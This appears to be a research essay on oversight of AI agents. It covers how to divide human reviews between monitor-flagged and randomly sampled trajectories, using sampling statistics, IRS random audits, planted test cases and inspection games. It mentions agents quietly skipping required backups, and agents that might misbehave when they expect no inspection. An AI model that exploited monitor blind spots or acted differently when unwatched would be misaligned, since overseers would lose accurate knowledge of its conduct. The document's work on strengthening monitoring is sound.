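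The stability of the estimates depends mostly on how many misses people find, and much less on the share of cases they check. A heart disease study with 32 missed cases gave stable results even though only 13% of its 14,273 patients had the definitive test. The invented organisation would need about 17 years of random review to find 32 misses.

Reviewers can also make mistakes. If they wrongly judged 0.1% of acceptable trajectories to be bad, a year of random review would produce between four and five false finds, more than the two real ones. A second person should therefore check every find, which takes little time when there are only a few a year.

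Random review works much better for common failures that the monitor can't see. Suppose that, in addition to the 100 bad trajectories, 1% of unflagged trajectories contain a type of failure that the monitor's developers never considered, such as agents quietly skipping a required backup. The chance that at least one turns up in 90 random reviews is:

1 − 0.99⁹⁰ = 60%

After four weeks, the chance is about 97%. The organisation would then know about a failure that happens roughly 1,000 times a week and that the monitor had never flagged. One clear example may also let developers write a search for others like it. Random review is therefore good at finding large blind spots quickly, even though it is poor at counting rare misses.

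### Unequal chances and weights

Random review can give some trajectories a higher chance of selection than others. The strict threshold misses 40 bad trajectories. Twenty of them are among the 669 trajectories that only the loose threshold flags, and the other 20 are spread among the remaining 98,921. If every trajectory had the same chance, the group of 669 would get less than one of the 90 weekly reviews on average, even though it contains half of the misses.

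Neyman allocation is a rule for dividing a sample among groups so that the estimate of the total varies as little as possible. It makes each group's share of the reviews proportional to:

group size × √(share bad × (1 − share bad))

The square root is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome, which measures how much the trajectories in a group differ from one another. If all of them were acceptable, one review would be as informative as a hundred. In the example, the rule gives:

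| Group | Trajectories | Share bad | Size × standard deviation | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 669 | 3.0% | 114 | 7 |
| All other unflagged | 98,921 | 0.02% | 1,406 | 83 |

Most reviews still go to the large group because it contributes most of the uncertainty, but a near-threshold trajectory now has about a 1 in 96 chance of being reviewed, compared with 1 in 1,192 for the others. The 90 reviews now give an estimate about as precise as 155 equal-chance reviews would. If the only aim were to find bad trajectories, using all 90 reviews near the threshold would be better and would find an average of 2.7 a week. However, the organisation would then learn nothing about the other 98,921 trajectories.

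The organisation must correct for the unequal chances before it estimates a total. Inverse-probability weighting counts each find as one divided by its chance of review, so a bad trajectory from the near-threshold group stands for 96 misses, and one from the large group stands for 1,192. In a typical year, reviewers might find 11 bad trajectories in the first group and 1 in the second. The weighted estimate is:

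(11 × 96 + 1 × 1,192) ÷ 52 ≈ 43 misses a week

If the organisation ignored the weights and assumed that all 4,680 reviewed actions had been equally likely to be chosen, it would estimate 255 misses a week from the 12 finds. The weighted estimate is correct on average, but more than half of it comes from the single find in the large group. The estimate would be 20 with no finds in that group and 66 with two.

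To use Neyman allocation, the organisation has to guess how common misbehaviour is in each group. A poor guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every trajectory has a known chance of review above zero. If the organisation decided that the large group was safe and stopped reviewing it, the blind spot would return. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) shows that the weighted estimate also holds only if an agent cannot tell beforehand what people will audit.

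### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service focuses its ordinary audits on tax returns that are likely to contain errors. Through its National Research Program, it also audits random samples from different groups of taxpayers. These random audits are meant to measure compliance, though they may also deter evasion.

According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, the IRS audited about 45,000 randomly selected returns for tax year 2001 and between 12,500 and 14,200 a year from 2006 to 2015. It then reduced the number to about 4,000 in most years because it had fewer resources.

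The IRS uses the results of its random audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time. It also uses them to estimate wrongly paid tax credits and to update the formula that selects ordinary audits. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) report in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* that the IRS fits this formula only to random audits, not targeted ones. The formula therefore doesn't inherit the blind spots of earlier selections.

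The IRS ended an earlier programme of random audits in the 1990s after complaints about the burden on honest taxpayers, who had to collect documents and often pay for professional help. Without new random audits, the formula it used to choose whom to audit went out of date. Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024) argues that this probably sent more auditors to compliant taxpayers and reduced revenue. Bennett describes how, when the IRS restarted random audits with a new method, it also audited a small sample the old way to check whether a change in the results came from taxpayers or from the method. An organisation that changes its review instructions could likewise review a small sample of actions under the old ones.

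Random audits have shown where people misreport their income. According to GAO, taxpayers misreported about 1% of income when employers or others also reported it to the IRS, and about 55% when there was little or no such reporting. The IRS estimated the total tax gap at $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016.

More than a quarter of that total is an estimate of tax that the auditors missed. They detected errors in the random audits equivalent to $145 billion a year in underreported individual income tax. The IRS then compared auditors with one another and estimated what the best one would have found in every case, which raised the figure to $278 billion. GAO criticised the IRS for not investigating why auditors miss so much. The adjustment may be too low, since it can't include errors that every auditor misses.

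The cost of these audits is harder to establish. GAO estimated that ordinary field audits opened in 2007 and 2008 cost $2,278 each on average. At that price, the roughly 13,000 random audits that IRS (2007) planned for each year would cost about $30 million, or roughly 2% of the $1.6 billion a year that the IRS then spent on audits. The actual cost was probably higher, because random audits cover nearly every line of a return.

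A sample of 13,000 is about 1 in 10,000 of the individual returns filed each year, but it can produce useful estimates because misreporting is common. GAO found that about 65% of people with income from their own business underreported it. If misreporting were as rare as misses are in the invented example, 13,000 random audits would find about five cases.

Henderson and colleagues, who include IRS staff, tested whether one set of audits could both collect tax and measure evasion. They used records of random audits from 2006 to 2014, for which the correct answers were known, and compared methods for selecting 600 returns a year. One method always took the returns with the highest predicted underpayment. Another favoured high-risk returns but gave the rest a known chance of selection and used inverse-probability weights.

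| Method | Underpaid tax found | Average error of the estimate | Typical variation of the estimate | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Risk-weighted random draw | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

The second method had to estimate total underpayment from a model's predictions. Its estimates varied little but were consistently wrong. The risk-weighted draw found nearly as much tax and was about right on average, although its estimate for any one year could be far off. The result supports weighted sampling for common problems, but it is weaker evidence for rare misbehaviour, because almost half of the fully random audits in this test found an error of at least $200.

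A random sample is also useful when the amount of reviewing changes, because the number of problems found changes with it. According to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*, audit revenue fell from $10 billion to $6.5 billion in fiscal 2025 as the IRS lost thousands of enforcement staff. The fall doesn't show that people evaded less tax, because fewer auditors will find less. Likewise, an organisation that cuts its review budget will find fewer bad trajectories whether or not its agents have improved.

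Measurement through audits is slow, and the public learns the results only if somebody publishes them. The IRS released its tax gap estimate for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022. It scheduled another for autumn 2025 but still had not published it in September 2026, according to *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (Bell, 2026).

### Adding a model's predictions

A model's predictions can still help with measurement if human labels correct them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a method that combines predictions for many cases with labels for a few. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that, in words, is:

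estimate = λ × average prediction for the unlabelled cases + average of (human label − λ × prediction) for the labelled cases

The first part comes from the model's predictions, and the second uses the labelled cases to correct it. λ (lambda) sets how much weight the predictions get. If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the model is biased, and a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as an estimate based on the labels alone.

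Suppose the invented organisation has a second model read all 99,590 unflagged trajectories. It marks 130 as bad, of which 30 are bad and 100 are acceptable, and it misses another 10 bad ones. With λ at 1, the method starts from the model's count of 130, and the human labels reduce this, on average, to the correct count of 40 bad trajectories.

With only 90 labels, however, the correction is very unreliable. Its variance depends on how often the human and the model disagree. They disagree on 110 trajectories, while only 40 are bad, so the estimate would have almost three times the variance of one that ignored the model. Reducing λ to its best value, about 0.23, would make the variance 17% lower than with human labels alone, which is the reduction that about 19 extra reviews a week would give.

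The organisation would gain more by using the model's marks to decide which trajectories to review. If it treated the 130 marked trajectories as a separate group under Neyman allocation, they would get about 5 of the 90 reviews, and the variance would fall by about 72%.

The method assumes nothing about how good the model is, but the labelled cases must be a random sample of the trajectories in question. The organisation can't use the 410 flagged trajectories for this, because they differ systematically from the unflagged ones. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so the correction won't account for failures that both the reviewers and the model miss.

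Confidence ranges can be misleading when finds are this rare. The simplest calculation uses the variation in the differences between human labels and predictions. In about nine weeks out of ten, the reviewer and the model would agree on all 90 trajectories. In those weeks, with λ at 1, the calculation would give 130 misses, more than three times the true number, with no uncertainty.

### Planted test cases

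An organisation can also plant known bad trajectories among the ordinary ones, much as Anthropic planted a dangerous command among its testers' permission prompts. These trajectories test the whole process if they are added before the monitor runs, but only the reviewers if they are added to the review queue.

Planting cases measures the monitor's detection rate much faster than random review does. If the organisation plants 100 cases and the monitor flags 60, the detection rate for those cases is 60%, with a 95% range of about 50% to 69%. The year of random review, which found two cases, gave a range of 28% to 92%.

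That precision applies only to the kinds of failure the organisation thought to plant. Suppose 80 of the 100 bad trajectories in the invented week are of familiar types, and the monitor flags 60 of them. The other 20 are of a type nobody has considered, and the monitor flags none. If the planted cases resemble the familiar types, the organisation would estimate a detection rate of 75%, although the true rate is 60%. Dividing the 60 bad trajectories found that week by 75%, it would estimate a total of 80 and therefore 20 misses, when the monitor actually missed 40.

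An organisation also can't estimate from planted cases alone how often misbehaviour occurs naturally, because it chose how many to plant. Planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones, because an agent that cuts corners unprompted may leave subtler traces than one told to misbehave.

Planted cases can, however, make random review more informative by testing the reviewers. A reviewer who opens only unflagged trajectories will almost never see a bad one, so the ordinary results don't show whether that reviewer is paying attention. If the organisation adds two planted cases to the random reviews each week, it has 104 tests after a year. Suppose reviewers recognise 83 of them, or 80%. If they are equally good at recognising natural misses, the estimate of 43 misses a week should rise to about 53. The organisation must remove the planted cases from the count before making this calculation,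 and reviewers must not be able to tell which cases are planted.

When random review finds an unfamiliar failure, the organisation can add variants of it to the planted cases. It can then find out within days how many of the variants the monitor catches, instead of waiting years for enough natural examples.

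## How should reviews be split between flagged and unflagged activity?

After reading all 410 flags above the strict threshold, reviewers in the invented organisation have 90 reviews a week left. They can spend them on the 669 trajectories that scored just below the threshold, of which 3% are bad, or on a random draw from all the unflagged trajectories, of which 0.04% are bad. The better choice depends on what the organisation wants from the reviews. It may want to:

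- catch harm now, which means opening the trajectories most likely to be bad
- measure misses, which means drawing unflagged trajectories by chance with known probabilities
- find new types of failure, which means looking at varied work, including work that resembles no past misbehaviour

To compare these aims, suppose the agents also have a hidden fault, like the skipped backups in the previous section. It affects 1% of the 98,921 trajectories that scored well below the threshold, or about 1,000 a week, and none of those just below it. The next table counts this fault only in the last column, not in the finds.

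| Random reviews per week | Reviews just below the threshold | Bad trajectories found per week | Misses found by random review per year | Chance of meeting the hidden fault within four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 62.7 | 0 | 0% |
| 25 | 65 | 62.0 | 0.5 | 63% |
| 50 | 40 | 61.2 | 1.0 | 86% |
| 90 | 0 | 60.0 | 1.9 | 97% |
| 500 (no flags read) | 0 | 0.2 | 10.4 | over 99.9% |

The best split depends on whether the aim is to catch harm, measure misses or find the hidden fault. Random reviews should take up none of the review budget if the only aim is to catch harm, and all of it if the only aim is to measure misses. Even with every review random, finding ten misses a year would leave the estimate uncertain by almost a factor of two in either direction. For finding the hidden fault, the first 25 random reviews help far more than the next 65.

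Measuring failures and discovering new ones also call for different samples. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes choosing exploratory cases for fraud investigators at random, by how unsure the classifier is, or with an algorithm that doesn't use fraud labels. An odd-looking trajectory may be more likely than a typical one to reveal a new failure. But if reviewers pick odd cases by eye, nobody knows what chance each trajectory had of being selected, so the results can't be scaled up to estimate how common failures are.

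### Highest scores only

The simplest rule uses only the monitor's scores. Reviewers open the highest-scoring unread trajectory, then the next, until they have used the week's 500 reviews. This rule finds the most misbehaviour as long as the scores are good.

Evidence from neighbouring fields generally supports this rule. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes a study of credit card data in which investigating the likeliest frauds gave high precision and was also the most useful for training the model. *Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization* (2018) tested whether early exploration pays off later. Exploratory methods chose the first 100 cases, and after that every method took the case with the highest predicted chance of fraud. The methods that started with exploration found less fraud early on and did not catch up until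 all the fraud had been found.

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) reaches a different conclusion about insurance. Insurers usually investigate the most suspicious claims, which can mislead a model about what fraud looks like. These results can all be right, because the top cases supply plenty of examples to learn from when the scores already rank most kinds of fraud highly, but they never include a kind that scores low.

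Inspecting only flagged actions can miss unsafe runs. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a language model inspected either every action in a run or only the actions that a preliminary gate flagged. With the gate, it made about 71% fewer inspections and its false-alarm rate fell from 11.8% to 5.9%, but it detected 72.8% of the 81 unsafe runs instead of 81.5%. It detected ten unsafe runs only when it inspected every action.

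### The price of random review

A fixed-percentage rule reserves the same share of every week's budget for random review. It needs a list of unflagged trajectories and a random number generator, and it works however bad the monitor's scores are. If the invented organisation reserves 18%, all 90 spare reviews go to unflagged trajectories chosen at random.

If those 90 reviews went to trajectories just below the threshold, they would find about 2.7 bad ones a week. Spent on randomly chosen trajectories, they find about 0.04, so reviewers miss about 138 bad trajectories a year that they would otherwise have caught. In return, the organisation gets a rough estimate of how many bad trajectories it misses, based on about two finds a year, and a good chance of noticing any large hidden fault.

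Reviewers catch one fewer bad trajectory for every 34 random reviews. The loss per review rises if the organisation reserves more than its 90 spare reviews, because each further random review takes the place of reviewing a flag above the strict threshold, where 14.6% of trajectories are bad on average. With a fixed percentage, the organisation reserves the same share for random review whether reviewers have time to spare or serious flags are waiting.

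Random cases are also dull to review. A reviewer in the invented organisation who reviewed only random cases would open about 2,500 trajectories for each bad one, which would take almost four months at 32 a day. *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity* (2023), a case study of security analysts who labelled emails, put only a small number of random and uncertain cases into each round. It suggests that analysts may be more motivated when they see a fair number of real anomalies, and that cases the algorithm is unsure about can frustrate them because they are often unsure too. Mixing random cases into the ordinary queue would at least keep any one reviewer from spending months without finding a bad trajectory.

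### A minimum for every risk class

If every trajectory has an equal chance of review, most reviews go to whatever the agents do most often. A rule with minimums first sorts trajectories into risk classes, draws a set number at random from each class, and gives the remaining reviews to the trajectories with the highest scores.

The classes need to reflect what an agent could damage. AWS's customer guidance, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Agents take low-risk, reversible actions on their own, take medium-risk ones with an operator's knowledge, and need explicit approval for anything high-risk or irreversible.

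*Harness-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of the software around agents' models, used a similar procedure to choose runs for error analysis. Within each band of scores, it took at least two runs of every task type where possible, then divided the remaining places among the types in proportion to their remaining runs. It also recorded every run's chance of selection.

Suppose the invented organisation uses three classes and draws ten unflagged trajectories a week from each. The highest-risk class has 2,000 unflagged trajectories, and an unknown failure affects 5% of them, all with low scores. The first three rules then compare as follows:

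| Rule for the 90 reviews | Just below the threshold | Random | Extra bad trajectories found per week | Chance per week of meeting the high-risk failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores only | 90 | 0 | 2.7 | 0% |
| Fixed share for random review | 0 | 90 | 0.04 | 9% |
| Ten per class, rest by score | 60 | 30 | 1.8 | 40% |

With minimums, the organisation keeps two-thirds of the extra catches. It is also more than four times as likely to notice the high-risk failure as it would be with equal-chance review, while doing a third as many random reviews.

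The benefit of a minimum for each class depends on classifying agents correctly. If someone has filed an agent with access to payments under low risk, the minimum for the high-risk class won't cover it. Minimums also add up, since two reviews for each of 45 classes would use all 90. The first few reviews provide little evidence. Ten clean reviews in one class are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%, and it would take a year of clean reviews to lower that limit to about 0.6%.

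### Expected harm per minute

None of these rules takes direct account of how much damage a bad trajectory does or how long a review takes. A rule that does so ranks each trajectory by:

priority = probability that it is bad × harm that review could prevent × reviewer accuracy ÷ minutes

The next table applies it to invented cases, assuming that reviewers recognise 80% of bad trajectories and that each review takes 15 minutes. One unit of harm is the harm done by an ordinary bad trajectory.

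| Trajectory | Probability bad | Harm | Harm prevented per 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the strict threshold | 14.6% | 1 | 7.8 |
| Just below the threshold | 3% | 1 | 1.6 |
| Low score, ordinary access | 0.02% | 1 | 0.01 |
| Low score, access to payments | 0.02% | 1,000 | 10.7 |

Unflagged trajectories can therefore rank above flagged ones if they could cause a rare but very severe harm. If 2,000 low-scoring trajectories a week have access to payments, this rule would assign all 500 reviews to them and none to flagged ones.

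That would be right only if the numbers are accurate. Before allowing for reviewer accuracy, 500 reviews of payment trajectories would uncover an expected 100 units of harm a week, compared with about 63 from reviewing the highest scores. If the true probability is 0.002% instead of the assumed 0.02%, they would uncover only 10, and the organisation would have given up 63 to get them. Showing by random review that the probability is no higher than 0.002% would take about 150,000 reviews in a row without a find, or 300 weeks of the whole budget, so the organisation could not check the guess in time to use it.

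Harm weights can matter just as much. Turan assigns a penalty of 1 for stopping a safe action, 50 for letting through an action that the guard should have blocked, and 1 for sending such an action to a person. For actions that are either safe or deserve blocking, asking a person is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds 2%. If the penalty for a miss were 10, that threshold would be 10%. On Turan's deliberately difficult set of actions, his weights led the guard to escalate almost everything. He acknowledges that he chose the value of 50 and that a less extreme one would change the result.

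The formula settles some questions that probabilities alone can't. In the earlier invented comparison, a team needed 200 minutes to find a bad trajectory among short ones and 1,250 among long ones, so the long ones deserve priority only if misbehaviour in them does more than about six times as much harm. Subtle misbehaviour ranks lower because it takes longer to review and people recognise it less often. The auditors in the study by Shenoy and colleagues had up to 90 minutes and rated about half of the sabotaged records as suspicious. At that speed and accuracy, each minute of review prevents about a ninth as much expected harm as in the table.

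The formula must include only harm that a review can still prevent, which may be very little once a payment has gone out.

Researchers have done little testing of this rule on AI agents. Turan lists as future work a policy that escalates actions according to the expected benefit of review.

### Matching cases to reviewers

Review accuracy also depends on which reviewer takes which cases. Suppose one reviewer recognises 90% of database damage and 80% of tampering with tests, and another recognises 60% and 75%. The first is better at both but has time for only half the cases. If the first takes the database cases and the second takes the test-tampering cases, they recognise 82.5% on average, compared with 70% under the opposite assignment.

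Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, developed a method called DeCCaF for making such assignments across a whole team. It has three parts:

1. A classifier estimates how likely each case is to be fraudulent.
2. A second model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge that case correctly. It learns from past cases, each of which only one analyst needs to have judged.
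3. A solver assigns the whole batch at once, so that the expected number of correct decisions is as high as possible without exceeding anyone's capacity.

Both models give more weight to more serious mistakes. Assigning the whole batch together matters because assigning cases one by one would use up the best analyst's time on whichever arrived first.

The test of DeCCaF used a public dataset of a million synthetic applications for bank accounts, 1.1% of them fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided the alerts equally among nine simulated analysts and the classifier, with some variation in capacity. The test covered six scenarios, which combined two alert rates with three cost ratios, and 25 variations of each. In the main cost setting, a missed fraud cost about 17 times as much as a wrongly rejected customer.

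DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average and did significantly better than the alternatives in five of the six scenarios. In the main cost setting with fewer alerts, mistakes cost 3.4 per 100 cases, compared with 4.0 for random assignment. In the sixth scenario, which was inconclusive, the cost was 0.79 compared with 0.80. Missed frauds were most expensive in that scenario, and the model's predictions of when an analyst would be right were worse than guessing.

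The simulated analysts made errors that depended on the features of each case, which is more realistic than a fixed error rate. But they didn't tire or learn, so the gain may be a different size with human analysts. DeCCaF also assigns only alerts to analysts, so an organisation would still have to decide how many unflagged trajectories to review.

If the method gives the best analyst the hardest cases, that person's results will look worse than those of colleagues with easy ones. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases. This would allow a fair comparison and provide fresh data for retraining, so random selection is useful within the flagged queue too.

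### Chances that rise with the score

Reviewers can give every trajectory some chance of review, and a larger chance to those with higher scores, instead of choosing between reviewing only the highest scores and drawing trajectories with equal chance.

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* proposes that insurers choose claims to investigate at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted chance of fraud. If ten car accident claims arrive in a day and an investigator has time for one, the usual practice is to take the claim with the highest prediction. Under the proposal, the others are sometimes chosen too. In simulations, selecting claims this way revealed the true pattern of fraud over time, but the paper leaves a proof that it always does so for later work.

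In the invented week, half of the 40 misses are just below the threshold and half are spread among the low scores. Sampling trajectories in proportion to their probability of being bad therefore puts 45 of the 90 reviews in each group. Reviewers then find about 1.35 extra bad trajectories a week, half as many as if they reviewed only the highest scores.

The estimate of misses is just as precise as with 90 equal-chance reviews. This holds generally when misbehaviour is rare and the probabilities are accurate. An organisation that trusts its scores at all can therefore measure misses as precisely as equal-chance review does and catch many more cases. The drawback is that only 45 reviews now go to low-scoring work, so the chance of finding the hidden fault in a given week falls from about 60% to 36%.

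The chance of review must never reach zero, and it shouldn't get too close. If a trajectory with a 1 in 100,000 chance of review turned out to be bad, it would count as 100,000 misses in the weighted estimate. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, set a floor for this reason. Their method uses human checks to correct the success rates that an AI judge gives to agents, and it sets each chance of review as follows:

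chance of review = the larger of the floor and λ × uncertainty, up to a maximum of 1

The uncertainty is the standard deviation of the outcome, as in Neyman allocation, and λ scales the chances of review to fit the budget. Nobody knows the uncertainty beforehand, so reviewers first check a random pilot sample and use the results to set the chances for a second wave.

The gain from this refinement was small in their simulations. With 20,000 agent runs, the variance of the two-wave estimate was 7.6% above that of an ideal allocation, compared with 7.7% for equal-chance review. With 500,000 runs, the two-wave figure fell to 1.8%. The simulations measured ordinary success and failure, and uneven sampling can help more when failures are rare and concentrated, as in the invented week. An organisation with only a few thousand runs may still be better off with a simple rule that its staff can follow.

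### Adjusting the split as results arrive

Bandit methods change the allocation as results come in. They are named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler who doesn't know which machine pays best has to split the money between the best one so far and others that might be better. An ε-greedy method picks a case at random with a small probability, ε (epsilon), and otherwise picks the case with the highest prediction. An optimistic method adds a bonus to cases with uncertain predictions so that they get reviewed.

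If such a method is rewarded only for the bad trajectories it finds, it will learn to stop random review. Suppose the invented organisation tries 45 reviews a week on trajectories just below the threshold and 45 on those with low scores. After four weeks, reviewers would have found about five bad trajectories in the first group and almost certainly none in the second. The method would then move nearly all the reviews to the first group, unless the organisation had set a minimum for random review or also rewarded the method for accurate estimates.

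Henderson and colleagues designed their tax audit experiment around both goals. Each year, a method selected 600 of more than 10,000 returns to audit. For the first two years, the selection was random. Results arrived a year late, as they often do in practice, so the 2008 selection could use only the results from 2006. The researchers repeated the process on 20 random subsets of the data.

Their own method, adaptive bin sampling, works like this each year:

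1. A model predicts the underpayment on every return from 500 items of information.
2. A formula turns the predictions into risk weights, with a setting for how strongly to favour high-risk returns.
3. The method sorts returns with similar weights into groups.
4. It draws a group, with a better chance for riskier groups, and then picks a return at random within it.
5. After the audits, it estimates total underpayment with inverse-probability weights and retrains the model.

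It can also take a few of the highest-risk returns outright, and a minimum chance for each group keeps the weights under control. The risk-weighted draw in the previous section was a cautious setting of this method. A bolder setting and the bandit methods did as follows:

| Method | Underpaid tax found | Average error of the estimate | Typical variation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic selection, estimate from the model | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 9.4% |
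| Highest predictions plus about 10% random, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Same audits, estimate from the random part only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, bolder setting | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |

The amounts of tax are too close for the experiment to distinguish, and also close to the $43.6 million from taking only the highest predictions. A small random share therefore cost little and reduced the average error from 16.4% to 6.1%. Adaptive bin sampling nearly eliminated that error, but its estimate for any one year varied much more than the model's.

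Auditing the returns with the highest predictions may have done so well partly because the predictions were poor. Henderson and colleagues found that many of the returns this method selected resembled those in a random sample, so it explored by accident. They warn that this might not be enough with a larger population and budget. The optimistic method audited people with high incomes more often because predictions for them were the least certain, but it didn't recover more money by doing so. With AI agents, a similar bonus for uncertainty might send reviewers to long, confusing trajectories only because the monitor's scores for them are unreliable.

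Tax errors are common, so the model learned a great deal from each year's audits. In the invented organisation, 90 random reviews a week produce about two finds a year, and developers may replace the agent before a bandit method can learn anything from those finds.

### The dispute over random quotas

Opponents of random quotas can point out that random reviews catch almost nothing. In the invented example, finding each natural miss takes about 620 hours of reviewing. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose audits that test whether staff understand the research work AI has done for them, and calculate how many random audits are needed to find at least one failure. A 99% chance takes 17 audits if 25% of the work would fail, and 90 if 5% would. They recommend relying more on signs of risk when failures are rarer.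 By the same calculation, a 99% chance of finding one of the invented organisation's misses would take about 11,500 random reviews, or two and a half years at 90 a week.

Random review catches few problems, which is a good argument against using it to stop harm but a weaker one against using it to measure harm. When a reviewer finds nothing wrong in a randomly chosen trajectory, the organisation still learns something about the other 99,589. But it should take the lost catches into account, and it shouldn't accept them for an estimate too rough to affect any decision.

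Privacy is a more serious objection in some settings. A trajectory can contain private messages, medical details or a client's code, and random review shows this material to a stranger without any suspicion of wrongdoing. Henderson and colleagues note that taxpayers may see an audit that finds nothing as unfair, and that it can make them less compliant later. In the invented organisation, nearly all of the 4,680 people or teams whose work was randomly reviewed in a year would have done nothing wrong.

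Reviewing flagged activity is also intrusive, and on a larger scale, because 350 of the 410 weekly flags are false alarms. An organisation can reduce the intrusion by removing names and secrets before review, using reviewers who already have access to the material, or sampling its own internal agents more heavily than its customers' agents. Each option has drawbacks. For example, redaction may remove the evidence, and internal agents may fail differently from customers' agents.

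The argument for random quotas is that the scores may be wrong in ways nobody knows about. The hidden fault, for example, affects about 1,000 trajectories a week. If every bad trajectory counts the same and the organisation can fix the fault as soon as it learns of it, finding the fault one week sooner prevents more bad trajectories than the organisation would miss in seven years by setting aside some reviews for random selection.

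That calculation makes random review look better than it usually is. Complaints or a broken system may well reveal a fault that affects 1,000 trajectories a week, and random review would then save no time. At 90 random reviews a week, finding a fault that affects only ten trajectories a week would take more than two years on average. Random review is most valuable for failures that are common but go unnoticed, such as skipped backups that nobody discovers until they need one. These failures are more likely after an organisation introduces a new agent, a new monitor or a new kind of work, so the case for random review is stronger then than after years of stable operation.

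### What to decide in advance

An organisation that decides its split between flagged and unflagged activity week by week can justify almost any choice afterwards. It can call random reviews wasted if they found nothing, or say it never intended to do them if it ran out of time. A defensible rule therefore has to specify five things before the results come in.

The aim has to be specific enough to calculate how many reviews it requires. Suppose the invented organisation wants at least a 90% chance of noticing, within four weeks, any failure that affects 1% of low-scoring trajectories. That takes about 231 random reviews over the four weeks, or 58 a week, which leaves 32 a week for trajectories just below the threshold. The same chance of noticing failures that affect 0.1% would require about 580 random reviews a week, which is more than its whole budget, so the organisation would know before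 starting that it couldn't meet that aim.

Someone with authority over the policy should set the harm weights by deciding how many ordinary cases a wrongful payment or a deleted database is worth. They should then calculate the ranking twice, using a high and a low guess for each uncertain probability. If a class of trajectories comes top in one ranking and bottom in the other, the organisation knows too little to rank it, and reviewing a fixed minimum from that class is safer than relying on either guess.

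The rule must also specify each trajectory's selection probability and prevent reviewers from changing it. A reviewer who skips a randomly selected case because it looks harmless or is long changes the sample. In the audits Bodkin and colleagues propose, auditors may take a first look at a case they chose themselves and then drop it, but they must audit any case selected under a random or coverage requirement.

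Organisations are most likely to drop a random quota when there is more to review than reviewers can handle. If 480 flags arrive in one week, the invented organisation is 38 reviews short of reading them all and doing its 58 random reviews. Dropping random review in busy weeks would leave those weeks out of the random sample, even though a surge in flags may mean that something about the agents has changed. The rule could instead reduce random review to 20 in such weeks, record the lower selection probability, and let the lowest-scoring flags expire as unread. For actions waiting for approval, AWS recommends time limits, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default.

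Finally, the organisation should state what finding would change the split. *FunnelAL* (2026), a method for finding examples of one class in a large collection, has such a trigger. It first shows people only the likeliest examples, then mixes in exploratory ones when average precision over the last three batches falls below 70%. That threshold would be useless in the invented organisation, where precision never gets near 70%. A better trigger there might be two confirmed misses from random review in one quarter. With the usual 40 misses a week and 58 random reviews, that would happen in about 4% of quarters. The hidden fault would raise the number of confirmed misses to seven or eight a quarter.

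Choosing the trigger beforehand matters because people who keep checking an estimate will eventually see it cross some threshold by chance. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 series of audits and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every agent run, up to 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the series. With a method designed for continuous checking, the figure was 99.5%, but the intervals were wider.

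In the invented organisation, 58 random reviews are 11.6% of the budget, but almost any other organisation would need a different percentage. The number of random reviews needed to notice a failure depends on how common the failure is and hardly at all on the size of the budget. With the same aim, an organisation with 5,000 reviews a week would need to reserve about 1.2% of them, and one with 100 would need to reserve 58%. The number of catches lost by reviewing at random also depends on how many of the next-ranked trajectories are bad. If 0.3% of them were bad instead of 3%, each random review would lose about a tenth as many catches.

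## Does it matter if the agent can anticipate inspections?

The invented week contains 100 bad trajectories regardless of how the organisation divides its reviews. This assumption is fair for honest mistakes, but perhaps not for misbehaviour that depends on the chance of discovery. A taxpayer who expects no audit may declare less income, and an agent might also act differently if it expects nobody to read its record.

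Mathematicians and economists study this problem with inspection games. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes an inspector who verifies that another party, the inspectee, follows legal rules. The inspector wants to deter violations and, if deterrence fails, to detect them as reliably and as early as possible. *Inspection Games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), traces the subject to 1960s work on arms control and disarmament.

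### A game with two choices each

Suppose a violation gains the inspectee 1 unit, and a violator whom the inspector catches also pays a penalty of 5. An inspection costs the inspector 1 and prevents all the harm, while an uninspected violation costs the inspector 10. These invented numbers give four outcomes:

| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | Inspector −1, inspectee 0 | Inspector −1, inspectee −4 |
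| **Inspector does not inspect** | Inspector 0, inspectee 0 | Inspector −10, inspectee +1 |

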